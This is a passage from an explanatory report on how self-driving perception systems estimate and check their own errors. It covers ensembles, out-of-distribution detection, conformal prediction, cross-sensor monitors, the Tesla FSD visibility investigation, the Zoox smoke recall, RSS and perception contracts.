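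CenterPoint and some other detectors score each class separately, so all the scores can be low. That avoids the false certainty, but the horse's scores may then all fall below the detection threshold, so the detector doesn't record it at all. Adding an "unknown" class helps only if the training data includes objects similar enough to the horse. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, cites earlier work in which networks that label every pixel of an image also produced spurious labels for unfamiliar objects.

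A well-calibrated detector can still make confident errors, because calibration describes averages. Suppose a detector labels 10,000 objects with 90 per cent confidence. Of these, 9,900 are in clear air, and 90.5 per cent of their labels are right. The other 100 are in smoke, and only 40 per cent of their labels are right. Overall, about 90 per cent of the labels are right, so the detector passes a calibration test. If the car then drives near a wildfire, where half of all objects are in smoke, only about 65 per cent of the labels given with 90 per cent confidence will be right. Such a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in is called *distribution shift*.

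### Ensembles and evidential networks

An *ensemble* is a group of networks with the same design that engineers train separately from different random starting points. The networks should mostly agree on familiar inputs. The training data says less about unfamiliar ones, so their outputs are more likely to differ there. The software averages the $M$ outputs and can measure disagreement as

$$I=H\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\Bigr)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

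where $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly. If five networks each give an object a 50 per cent chance of being a pedestrian, $I$ is zero, because they all find the object equally ambiguous. If they give 90, 80, 50, 20 and 10 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but $I$ rises to 0.22.

$I$ is also zero if all five networks assign a 1 per cent probability of being a pedestrian to an object that is one. This can easily happen, because the networks share a design and were trained on the same data. An ensemble of five also needs about five times as much computing as a single network, both in training and in the car. Monte Carlo dropout, described in the previous section, avoids the extra training but still needs several passes for each frame.

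Ensembles and dropout both did badly in a recent test on crowded streets. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applied them to 3D detection on nuScenes. Each pass produces its own set of boxes, and boxes for the same object must be matched before they can be compared. This matching often failed where many objects stood close together. Both methods were less accurate than those that need only one pass, and their uncertainty estimates were worse, erring mostly toward overconfidence. More passes required more computation without improving the results.

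*Query2Uncertainty* proposes a competing method, so its researchers had less reason to optimize the ensembles, although they tried several settings for grouping the boxes. They suggest that earlier work looked better because it used KITTI, which has fewer objects per scene and only three classes. Grouping also can't help when every network misses a cyclist, because there are no boxes to compare.

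An *evidential network* tries to get a similar measure from a single pass. For each of $K$ classes, it outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$, which is zero or more. The class probabilities and the overall uncertainty $u$ are then

$$p_k=\frac{e_k+1}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1)$$

With three classes and no evidence for any of them, each class has a probability of one third and $u$ is 1. With evidence of 9 for each class, the probabilities are still one third, but $u$ falls to 0.1. Unlike softmax probabilities, $u$ therefore distinguishes an object the network has no evidence about from one that looks equally like a car, a pedestrian and a cyclist.

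This takes little more computation than an ordinary network, but the network has to learn how much evidence to output, and the training labels give only each object's class, not the correct amount of evidence. Ordinary training doesn't force the evidence to be low for an unfamiliar object such as a horse, so the network may output strong evidence that the horse is a car. Some versions train on extra examples of unfamiliar objects, which helps if the unfamiliar objects the car encounters on the road resemble those examples.

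### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach ignores the network's answer and checks whether the input resembles the training data. Inside the network, each input becomes a list of numbers called *features*. Engineers can fit a probability distribution to the features of the training data, often a Gaussian mixture:

$$p(z)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here $z$ is the feature list for a new input, and each part of the mixture is a bell curve in many dimensions with weight $\pi_k$, centre $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. If $p(z)$ is very low, the software flags the input as *out-of-distribution* (OOD), even if the network gives it a class probability of 0.99. This needs one pass through the network and a calculation that takes fairly little compute.

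*OCCUQ* (2025) used this method with a network that divides the space around the car into small cubes and predicts from six cameras what each cube contains. The researchers trained the network on nuScenes and tested whether it could recognise a deliberately corrupted copy of that data. The method consistently did better than dropout with five passes and ensembles of three or five networks. They didn't compare it with an evidential network.

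The *OCCUQ* result is good evidence that feature density can detect degraded camera images, but weaker evidence that it can detect single unfamiliar objects. No dataset marked which individual cubes were unfamiliar, so *OCCUQ* scored whole scenes and regions instead. A mattress on an otherwise normal road may also be much harder to detect than a corrupted image, because it changes only a few features, while a corrupted image differs from the training data over a large area.

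According to *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), camera researchers commonly test networks on unfamiliar objects by pasting objects from other photographs into street scenes, while lidar researchers usually treat rare or excluded classes in an existing driving dataset as unfamiliar. A network may detect a pasted object by its odd edges or lighting rather than by its unfamiliarity. An excluded class may have appeared in the training data as unlabelled background, in which case the network has learned to ignore it.

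Better lidar tests are only now becoming available. In July 2025, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* reported that lidar research was limited and had no dedicated benchmark. By November, *Relative Energy Learning* had described one, STU, which covers a range of realistic road hazards and labels them point by point and as whole objects.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many confident errors, because perception software also makes mistakes on familiar inputs. The software may miss an ordinary pedestrian half hidden by a van, in a scene much like thousands in its training data, and the detector would not flag the scene. The detector would, however, flag a truck with strange paintwork even if the software handled it without difficulty.

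### Predicting missed objects

A more direct approach is to train a second network to recognise when the detector has missed something. This network is a *runtime monitor*, software that checks during the drive whether another component's output can be trusted. It reads the detector's *activations*, the numbers its internal layers produce, so it doesn't need a box or score for the missing object. According to *TRIM*, earlier studies found measurable signs of coming failures in these activations, first in camera detectors and more recently in lidar ones.

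To train such a monitor, engineers run the detector on labelled recordings and mark the frames where it failed. Earlier monitors for camera detectors were trained to predict a frame's mean average precision, the usual accuracy score. *LFA* (2026) does not use this score because averaging over classes can hide a single missed object. It marks a frame as an error if any real object has no detection of the same class with an overlap of at least 0.5.

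This rule gives a clear target but counts some harmless frames as errors. If a detected box is the right size but is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width, the overlap falls below 0.5 and the object counts as missed. Busy frames are a bigger problem. If a detector has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each object, it has a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one in a frame of 20. The monitor could then correctly raise an alarm in most of these frames while giving the planner almost no information about where the danger was.

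Narrowing the target should help. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) aims specifically to detect misses of safety-critical objects. *TRIM* follows the activations over several frames, since a single frame may not show signs of a coming miss. It works alongside an existing lidar detector without changing or retraining it, so it mainly requires labelled recordings and some extra computing.

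These monitors still learn from labelled misses. If the detector misses cyclists in heavy rain and the recordings contain no heavy rain, the monitor has no examples of that failure to learn from. Distribution shift can therefore make the detector and its monitor fail together, as it can with the members of an ensemble. Checks that use a second source of information avoid some of these shared failures.

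### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* puts a range around an existing network's output, with a mathematical guarantee of how often the range will contain the true value. It doesn't require the network to be accurate or its errors to follow a bell curve.

To get a 95 per cent range for the sideways position of cyclists, engineers first set aside some labelled examples that the network did not train on, say 999. They run the network on each one and record how far its estimate was from the true position. Then they sort these 999 errors and take the one at position

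$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\alpha$ is the allowed failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k=1{,}000\times0.95=950$. If the 950th smallest error is 0.42 metres, the software adds 0.42 metres on either side of every new estimate.

The proof is short. Include the new cyclist and there are 1,000 errors. If the new case is the same kind of case as the other 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it is no larger than the 950th of the recorded errors is therefore at least 95 per cent. In general, for an input $X$ with true value $Y$ and range $C(X)$,

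$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\geq 1-\alpha$$

When the network predicts a class, the same method produces a set of labels. Engineers score each example as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct class, and find the cut-off in the same way. A person pushing a bicycle might then be labelled "bicycle or pedestrian", and the planner could prepare for both. The guarantee still holds for a poor network, but the ranges are wide and the sets contain many labels.

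The method takes almost no computation in the car, since it only adds a stored number to each estimate, but stricter limits need more data. With fewer than 999 examples, no finite range can guarantee 99.9 per cent, because $k$ would be larger than $n$. A limit of one failure in a million needs at least 999,999 examples.

The proof depends on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the cases, including the new one, would not change their joint probability. Driving data often break this condition. A lidar records about ten frames a second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from 20 drives contain much less information than 10,000 separate encounters. If the car moves to a new city, or winter comes, the new frames no longer resemble the old ones. A software update to the planner can also change the data, because a car that passes cyclists more closely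 sees them from different positions.

Engineers can partly fix this by choosing one frame at random from each drive. The guarantee then applies to a random frame from another drive of the same kind, but the number of drives limits how strict it can be. Even with all 1,000 drives in nuScenes, the strictest possible guarantee would be about 99.9 per cent.

A guarantee that holds on average across frames also need not hold in a rare scene. Suppose one frame in 1,000 contains heavy smoke. The range could miss the true value in every smoky frame and still contain it in 95 per cent of all frames if it succeeded in 95.1 per cent of the others. Statisticians have proved that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions about the data.

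Using a separate range for each condition is a partial solution. Engineers could collect 999 examples in smoke and calculate a wider range from them. But this only works if they thought to include smoke as a condition and the software can recognise it.

The guarantee also holds only for an object picked at random, whereas the planner picks the gap that looks widest. Because of the optimizer's curse, described in the second section, ranges for the objects beside the chosen path may fail more than 5 per cent of the time, even if the data are exchangeable. The ranges also cover only detected objects, so they don't protect a cyclist the detector missed.

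### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a dangerous silent error occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving. A monitor checks the perception system every second and raises a false alarm in only one check out of 10,000. Over 10,000 hours, it makes 36 million checks, so it raises about 3,600 false alarms and at most one true one. Even if it never misses a dangerous error, the chance that a given alarm is true is

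$$\frac{1}{1+3{,}600}\approx0.028\%$$

The planner has to choose a response to each alarm, even if alarms come only every 2.8 hours. With the earlier penalties of 1,000 for hitting a person and 1 for braking hard, it should brake when the probability of a collision exceeds 0.1 per cent. An alarm with a 0.028 per cent chance of being true doesn't reach that threshold, even if every dangerous error would otherwise end in a collision. Slowing slightly might still be worthwhile, because the threshold falls to 0.01 per cent if slowing has a penalty of 0.1 and is enough to prevent the collision.

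Ignoring brief alarms can help a lot, depending on what causes them. The table shows how many separate false warnings the monitor would give in 10,000 hours if it warned only after several checks in a row raised an alarm. The overall false-alarm rate is one in 10,000 checks in every column, but the chance that a false alarm continues into the next check varies.

| Alarms required in a row | Independent false alarms | 50% chance of continuing | 90% chance of continuing |
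|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 360 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 900 | 324 |
| 3 | Almost none | 450 | 292 |

Low sun or a wet road affects many checks in succession, so false alarms are not independent. If they were, requiring two in a row would nearly eliminate them. The columns that don't assume independence are more realistic, and in the last of these, waiting for a third alarm removes only 19 per cent of the false warnings.

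Waiting also delays the response. Three checks a second apart add two seconds, but in the earlier pedestrian example the car had to start braking within 1.75 seconds. Checking ten times a second would cut the delay to 0.2 seconds. However, it would also multiply the number of checks by ten, and checks that close together are even more likely to repeat the same false alarm.

The monitor could instead report only errors that would change the plan. A possible missed object matters if it could be in the car's lane, but hardly at all if it would be behind a fence. If one false alarm in 50 concerns a place that matters, 3,600 false alarms become 72, and the chance that an alarm is true rises to about 1.4 per cent. If the monitor also requires three alarms in a row, and a false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of continuing each time, nine false alarms remain and the chance that an alarm is true rises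 to about 10 per cent. At these levels, braking is clearly justified.

The one-in-50 figure is only an illustration, and real false alarms may be more common in the busy places where the plan is sensitive to them. The monitor also has to locate the suspected error, which a label for the whole frame can't do. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* warns that perception can be confident near the car's path and still lead to an unsafe decision. But its relevance test would still filter out an alarm about a missed cyclist, for the reason given in the previous section.

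It is also hard to measure how many dangerous errors a monitor catches, because they are rare. If one occurs every 10,000 hours of driving, collecting 30 would take about 300,000 hours. If the monitor caught 27 of them, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 74 to 98 per cent. Researchers therefore test on corrupted images and staged hazards, which produce enough failures to count, but these failures may not resemble the ones that matter on the road.

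### Tesla's software in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced a *degradation detection system*, a runtime monitor that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating this monitor on 17 October 2024, after four crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the agency's findings so far and covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA included further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA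 steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency is examining whether six more crashes are related.

A late warning does little to help a driver who has been relying on the system. In its July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA said the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they needed to intervene.

Tesla started developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla has also said publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting removes the effect of glare on its cameras. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced the technique or which cars had it.

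The nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails, because they don't include the drives on which it warned the driver in time. NHTSA also believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying them consistently.

On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026). In its July letter, the agency asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. The agency also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, though Tesla can list only those it has found or thought of.

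In the letter, NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, but does not describe its contents.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for all or part of eight of them, including those about the crashes, photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". After another Tesla crash on 13 October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the investigation as an engineering analysis. NHTSA has therefore raised serious concerns about the monitor but has not established a defect.

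### Zoox and heavy smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came to a street where heavy smoke hid an active fire scene that firefighters had not yet marked with cones. The car drove into the scene, then braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. A remote worker guided it back out, after which the firefighters closed two of the three lanes with cones. Nobody was hurt.

In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes, but leaves the field for the cause blank. The hard braking suggests the car recognised a problem only once it was inside the scene, but the filing doesn't record what the car detected or when.

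Perception software needs to handle thin and dense smoke differently. A car can safely drive through thin smoke, and Autoware's obstacle segmentation is designed to leave it out. Dense smoke can hide a fire engine or a person, so the car should treat the space behind it as unknown. Software that removes smoke from the scene as a harmless object, and then treats the space it occupied as free, would mark the road as clear without knowing whether it is. It is not publicly known whether Zoox's software did this.

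Zoox filed the recall on 8 July for all 105 robotaxis that had used the software on public roads since 23 April. As an interim measure, it strengthened its procedures for keeping cars away from active fires. On 15 July it sent the affected cars an update that it says "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke. The car therefore already had some ability to recognise smoke, but this was not enough on 20 June.

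Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind. But it had only about 100 cars, which had driven on that software for less than two months before the incident, so the review is weak evidence of how rare the problem is. Other companies' cars have also had trouble at emergency scenes. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) quotes a letter in which the head of NHTSA tells self-driving companies that the agency has documented multiple cases of robotaxis driving into emergency scenes.

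## Independent checks on the world representation

When a detector is wrong but its confidence score is high, the score gives no warning of the error, though a second source of information sometimes can. If the camera software reports an empty lane and the radar reports something solid in it, at least one of them is wrong, whatever their confidence scores. Engineers can compare one sensor with another, the current frame with earlier ones, or the object list with a map and the laws of motion.

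### What a comparison can reveal

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test vehicle that runs a camera detector and a lidar detector and compares their object lists. In one test, the camera detector classified a poster as a truck. The lidar detector found only a few scattered points there and did not classify them, so the two lists disagreed.

A disagreement shows that at least one sensor is wrong, but not which one. Lidar was right about the poster, yet a rule that always preferred lidar would fail on many small objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same recordings. Of the traffic cones, 16.8 per cent were detected only by the camera and 14.3 per cent only by lidar. For trucks, the figures were 2.9 and 24.2 per cent. Which sensor to trust therefore depends on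 the type of object, but the sensors may disagree about the type.

Earlier frames can help show which sensor is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from recent ones and the car's own motion, then measuring how far each sensor's readings differ from the prediction. If the camera's readings differ much more than the radar's, the camera is probably at fault. But a child suddenly running into the road also makes readings differ from the prediction, so the software shouldn't reject a reading for that reason alone.

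Comparing a pedestrian's position across frames could have exposed the speed error described in the second section, where she walked towards the road at 1.5 m/s and perception reported her speed as zero. After half a second she had moved 0.75 metres. If each position estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.28 metres, so noise alone would rarely produce a shift that large. The check would catch the error about a second before the car had to brake. The check needs an object's earlier positions, which Uber's software in Tempe discarded whenever the object's label changed.

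*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) combines sensor comparisons with plausibility checks in a monitor much simpler than the main perception system. The monitor checks for position errors of about 1 metre or more, because these can place a vehicle in the wrong lane. According to the paper, a simpler monitor can detect only some of the main system's errors. A map allows further checks, such as whether a reported car is inside a building, but it is least reliable where the road has just changed, as in a new construction zone.

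### Finding the faulty module

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) uses such comparisons to diagnose faults. Engineers draw a *diagnostic graph*, which links the perception modules to the tests that compare their outputs. When some tests fail, one version of the method looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the results. For example, if lidar and radar agree with each other but not with the camera, a single camera fault would explain the results; otherwise, lidar and radar would both have to be wrong in the same way. Other versions calculate the probability of each fault or train a neural network to predict the faults.

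The explanation with the fewest faults can be wrong. In fog, the camera and lidar may both miss a stopped car that radar detects. Since the camera and lidar agree, the method would blame the radar, the only sensor that was right. According to *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), diagnosis is hard because several modules can be wrong and still consistent with each other. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) presents a method that predicts what perception would output under each possible fault, and uses the robot's control commands to make the faults easier to tell apart.

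Many faults have no effect on the plan, so a car that stopped for every one would hardly be usable. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore estimate how much danger a diagnosed fault adds. Their method builds an alternative scene that fits the diagnosis, for example by adding an object that only the radar detected. It then forecasts both scenes many times and calculates

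$$R=P(B>\theta\mid A\leq\theta)$$

Here $A$ is a danger score for the car's plan in the reported scene, $B$ is the score in the alternative scene, and $\theta$ is a level that $A$ stays below in, say, 99 per cent of the forecasts. A missed car on a side street hardly changes the score, but a missed car in the self-driving car's path raises it a lot. The monitor raises an alarm if $R$ is above 0.9 with at least 90 per cent confidence.

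The team tested this on 100 simulated scenarios with deliberate perception faults, 24 of which ended in a collision. Precision is the share of alarms that came before a collision, and recall is the share of collisions that had an alarm.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Average warning before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonante and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.92 | 4.7 s |
| Collision probability alone | 0.28 | 0.92 | 4.3 s |
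| Assuming everyone steers towards a collision | 0.24 | 0.96 | 7.1 s |

The worst-case method had a precision of 0.24, the same as a monitor would have if it raised an alarm in every scenario, so it barely separated dangerous faults from harmless ones. The new method missed 2 of the 24 collisions and raised 5 false alarms. With so few collisions, its true recall could be from about 73 to 99 per cent. The median warning time was 3 seconds, which is enough to stop from 15 m/s when braking at 6 m/s².

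The test assumed that another monitor had already found the fault. Antonante and colleagues built each alternative scene by adding small errors to the true one, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres for position, so their method always started from nearly the right answer. The results suggest that software can pick out the dangerous faults once it has a good diagnosis, but they don't show how often it would catch a silent error on the road.

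### When two channels fail together

Suppose a car has two separate perception channels, and each misses an object once in 1,000 cases. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million cases. Now suppose a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's misses has a common cause that makes both fail. With a miss rate of $p$ for each channel, the chance that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss})=\beta p+\bigl[(1-\beta)p\bigr]^2$$

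For $\beta=0.05$, this is $0.00005+0.0000009$, or about one in 20,000. A common cause behind 5 per cent of misses makes joint misses about 50 times as frequent as they would be if all misses were independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |

A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because the common cause would make all three fail and the rate would stay at about one in 20,000. Engineers would gain more from a second channel that fails for different reasons. Cost also limits that choice. *TRIM* notes that extra sensors used only for monitoring are not always worth the expense in production cars.

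Redundancy is also attractive because it could reduce testing. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) cites estimates that it would take hundreds of millions to billions of kilometres of driving to show directly that automated cars drive more safely than people. As in the earlier calculation, about 3,000 cases without a miss would support a miss rate below one in 1,000 for each channel. If the two channels were known to be independent, these tests would support a joint miss rate of about one in a million, which would otherwise take 3 million cases. But a team would have to establish that independence, and even ruling out a joint miss rate of one in 20,000 would take about 60,000 cases without a joint miss.

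Measurements by Cao and colleagues on 187,544 labelled objects in the nuScenes recordings suggest that camera and lidar misses are far from independent. The last column gives the product of the two separate miss rates.

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
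| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

Within 10 metres, the camera missed a third of the objects that lidar missed, compared with 19 per cent of all objects. Small or mostly hidden objects are hard for both sensors to detect, which probably explains much of the overlap. These rates are much higher than a working robotaxi's should be, because they come from research detectors, each object is counted in each frame without tracking, and a badly placed box counts as a miss. The analysis also leaves out weather and lighting, which could be important causes of misses by both sensors.

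Researchers disagree about how much weather matters. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) accepts that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. It argues that the sensors can still be approximately independent because the camera misses real objects, while lidar reports false ones where particles reflect its beam. But lidar also loses range, which falls to a tenth of normal in haze and a hundredth in dense fog, according to a rule of thumb in *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Lidar then misses real objects too, which makes the argument for independence much weaker.

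Other shared faults are unrelated to the weather. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify camera, lidar and radar faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software or a combination. They have released 94 routines that add such faults to recorded data, so developers can test the effect of two at once. They also warn that combining sensors can mask a degraded one without identifying it. The car may then drive normally on the remaining sensor, with less protection than its designers intended.

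Two outputs from the same sensor can have related errors. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that position and velocity errors in a camera's object tracking were correlated, and says that safety calculations have to model such dependencies. Comparing an object's speed with its change in position is therefore a weaker check if both measurements come from the same camera.

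### A simple channel that can brake

Bansal and colleagues built a second channel to find anything solid that the car might hit, a much simpler task than full perception. The main system, Apollo 5.0, does the normal driving, while a program called Depth Clustering searches the raw lidar points for obstacles without using a neural network.

A lidar of this type stacks its beams vertically, so each direction gives a column of points. The program treats the lowest point as road and calculates the slope from each point to the next. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees at a point, the program marks that point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle. It doesn't classify the obstacle, because the car has to avoid it whatever it is.

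Because the geometry is simple, engineers can calculate in advance what the step that separates obstacles from the ground can detect. For the main lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings, the minimum detectable height was under half a metre everywhere within 75 metres. The calculation does not cover the later steps that filter noise and draw boxes.

During the drive, the safety channel compares the obstacles it detects with Apollo's object list. If an obstacle has no match in the list and could be in the car's path before the car can stop, the channel overrides the planner and brakes.

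The team tested the obstacle detection on 16 clear-weather scenes from the same dataset. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the main lidar to detect. An automatic check matched 7,402 of these to a detection, and the researchers examined the other 163 by hand. They concluded that the program had missed none of them, because in 153 cases the human label was too large or out of place, and in the other 10 the program had split one vehicle into several boxes.

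The program had no misses in 7,565 cases, but these came from only 16 scenes, in which the same objects appear frame after frame. They therefore provide much less evidence than 7,565 independent cases, which would put the miss rate below about one in 2,500 with 95 per cent confidence. The result is still encouraging, especially as there is a geometric reason why the program should find such objects.

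To guarantee a stop, the car also has to limit its speed. If the channel reliably detects obstacles at a distance $D$, the car brakes at $a$, and the software takes a time $L$ to respond, the highest safe speed is

$$v_{safe}=\sqrt{(aL)^2+2aD}-aL$$

In the simulator, $D$ was about 21 metres for the rear of a car. With optimistic values for braking (7.5 m/s²) and delay (0.01 seconds), the limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). Braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, as in the earlier pedestrian example, reduces the limit to 14 m/s (51 km/h). In dense fog, the car would have to drive very slowly.

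The researchers ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle. In some runs, they deleted that vehicle from Apollo's object list. At speeds below the limit, these runs had the same outcomes as runs in which the car braked from the start.

The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and, by extension, those moving away. The channel can't steer, and it makes the car brake for some false detections. It checks only whether the main system has detected an obstacle. If Apollo's list has a pedestrian in the right place but wrongly gives a speed of zero, the channel finds a match and doesn't intervene. Bansal and colleagues list the Tempe crash among those that motivated their work, but Uber's software tracked the woman until impact, so a check like this might well have let the car drive on. It also wouldn't respond to a closed lane or a school bus's flashing lights.

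### A safe distance from a wrong speed

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye introduced in 2017, sets distances for moving traffic as well. Its aim is that a car never causes a crash, since no car can guarantee that others won't hit it. For one car following another, *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum safe gap as

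$$d_{min}=v_r\rho+\frac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and has a response time of $\rho$, and the front car travels at $v_f$. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at $a$ throughout its response time and then brakes at only $b_{min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{max}$.

Suppose the following car drives at 20 m/s with a response time of 0.5 seconds, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{min}$ is 4 m/s² and $b_{max}$ is 8 m/s². If the lead car is doing 10 m/s, the safe gap is

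$$10+0.25+55.1-6.25\approx59\text{ metres}$$

If perception reports the lead car's speed as 15 m/s, the last term grows to 14.1 and the formula gives 51 metres. A car that keeps this shorter gap follows the rule but is 8 metres too close. In the worst case, it hits the lead car at about 28 km/h. Braking at 4.7 m/s² instead of 4 would prevent the crash, so the error uses up a safety margin but doesn't by itself make a collision certain.

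An RSS check that reads the same object list as the planner is affected by the same errors in that list. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the RSS rules, including the evasive response required whenever the gap is too short. But the proof is about the true gap and speeds, so it doesn't cover a car that has measured them wrongly. If the lead car is missing from the list, the software has no gap to check.

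*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes adding some distance in case the sensors are slightly off. In the example, a developer who expects speed errors of up to 5 m/s could subtract 5 m/s from the reported speed, which restores the 59-metre gap. The paper also uses RSS to decide which errors matter. Missing an object 50 metres off the road would not count as a safety failure, because RSS would not have required a different action.

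The braking values are also assumptions about the world. If ice limits the following car to 2 m/s² while the lead car can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap is 114 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that using worst-case values everywhere would produce a car few people want to use. It suggests dividing the operating conditions into small regions and proving safety in each. The car must then know which region it is in, so an undetected patch of ice could invalidate the proof, just as a wrong speed could.

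### Contracts for perception errors

A *perception contract* states how wrong perception may be before a safety proof stops working. For each true state $x$, such as the car's position in its lane, the contract $M(x)$ is a set of allowed perception outputs. The real output $h(x,e)$ must lie in that set under every condition $e$ that the contract covers:

$$h(x,e)\in M(x)$$

The car must also stay safe if its controller receives any output in the set, including the worst one.

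Take a car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, with 0.75 metres to spare on each side. Every half second, the controller corrects a fifth of the offset that perception reports, while wind and the slope of the road push the car sideways by up to 5 centimetres. If the perceived offset is never wrong by more than 0.5 metres, the true offset after any correction is at most

$$0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.5+0.05=0.75\text{ metres}$$

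so the car stays in its lane. The contract for this controller is therefore an error of at most 0.5 metres.

Suppose low sun makes the software misplace the lane by 0.9 metres. The controller steers towards the false centre, and even without wind the car crosses the line after nine corrections, or 4.5 seconds. Meanwhile, the perceived offset shrinks steadily towards zero, so the controller appears to be working. The proof was correct, but one of its conditions no longer holds, and nothing inside the control loop can detect that. The car needs a separate check, such as comparing the camera's lane position with the map or with lidar returns from the kerb.

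According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have built perception contracts from data for vision-based lane keeping and automated landing, and have used them to prove, for example, that a car stays within its lane. Building a contract can also show where it fails. In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues studied an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates. Their method identified a low sun as a condition that could break the guarantee.

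The method in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses a contract in reverse while the system is running, working out which true states could have produced the observed output and then applying a risk measure to them. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) presents a similar method that learns how large the error in a given output might be, so that the planner can allow for it.

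Conformal prediction, described in the previous section, can provide the bounds. A single bound would have to cover the worst situations, so *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) calculates separate bounds for different regions of the state. However, the total failure allowance must be split among the regions. With ten regions and a total allowance of 5 per cent, each bound may fail only 0.5 per cent of the time, which requires at least 199 labelled examples per region. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues for dividing the bounds by state because perception error often depends more on the state than on elapsed time.

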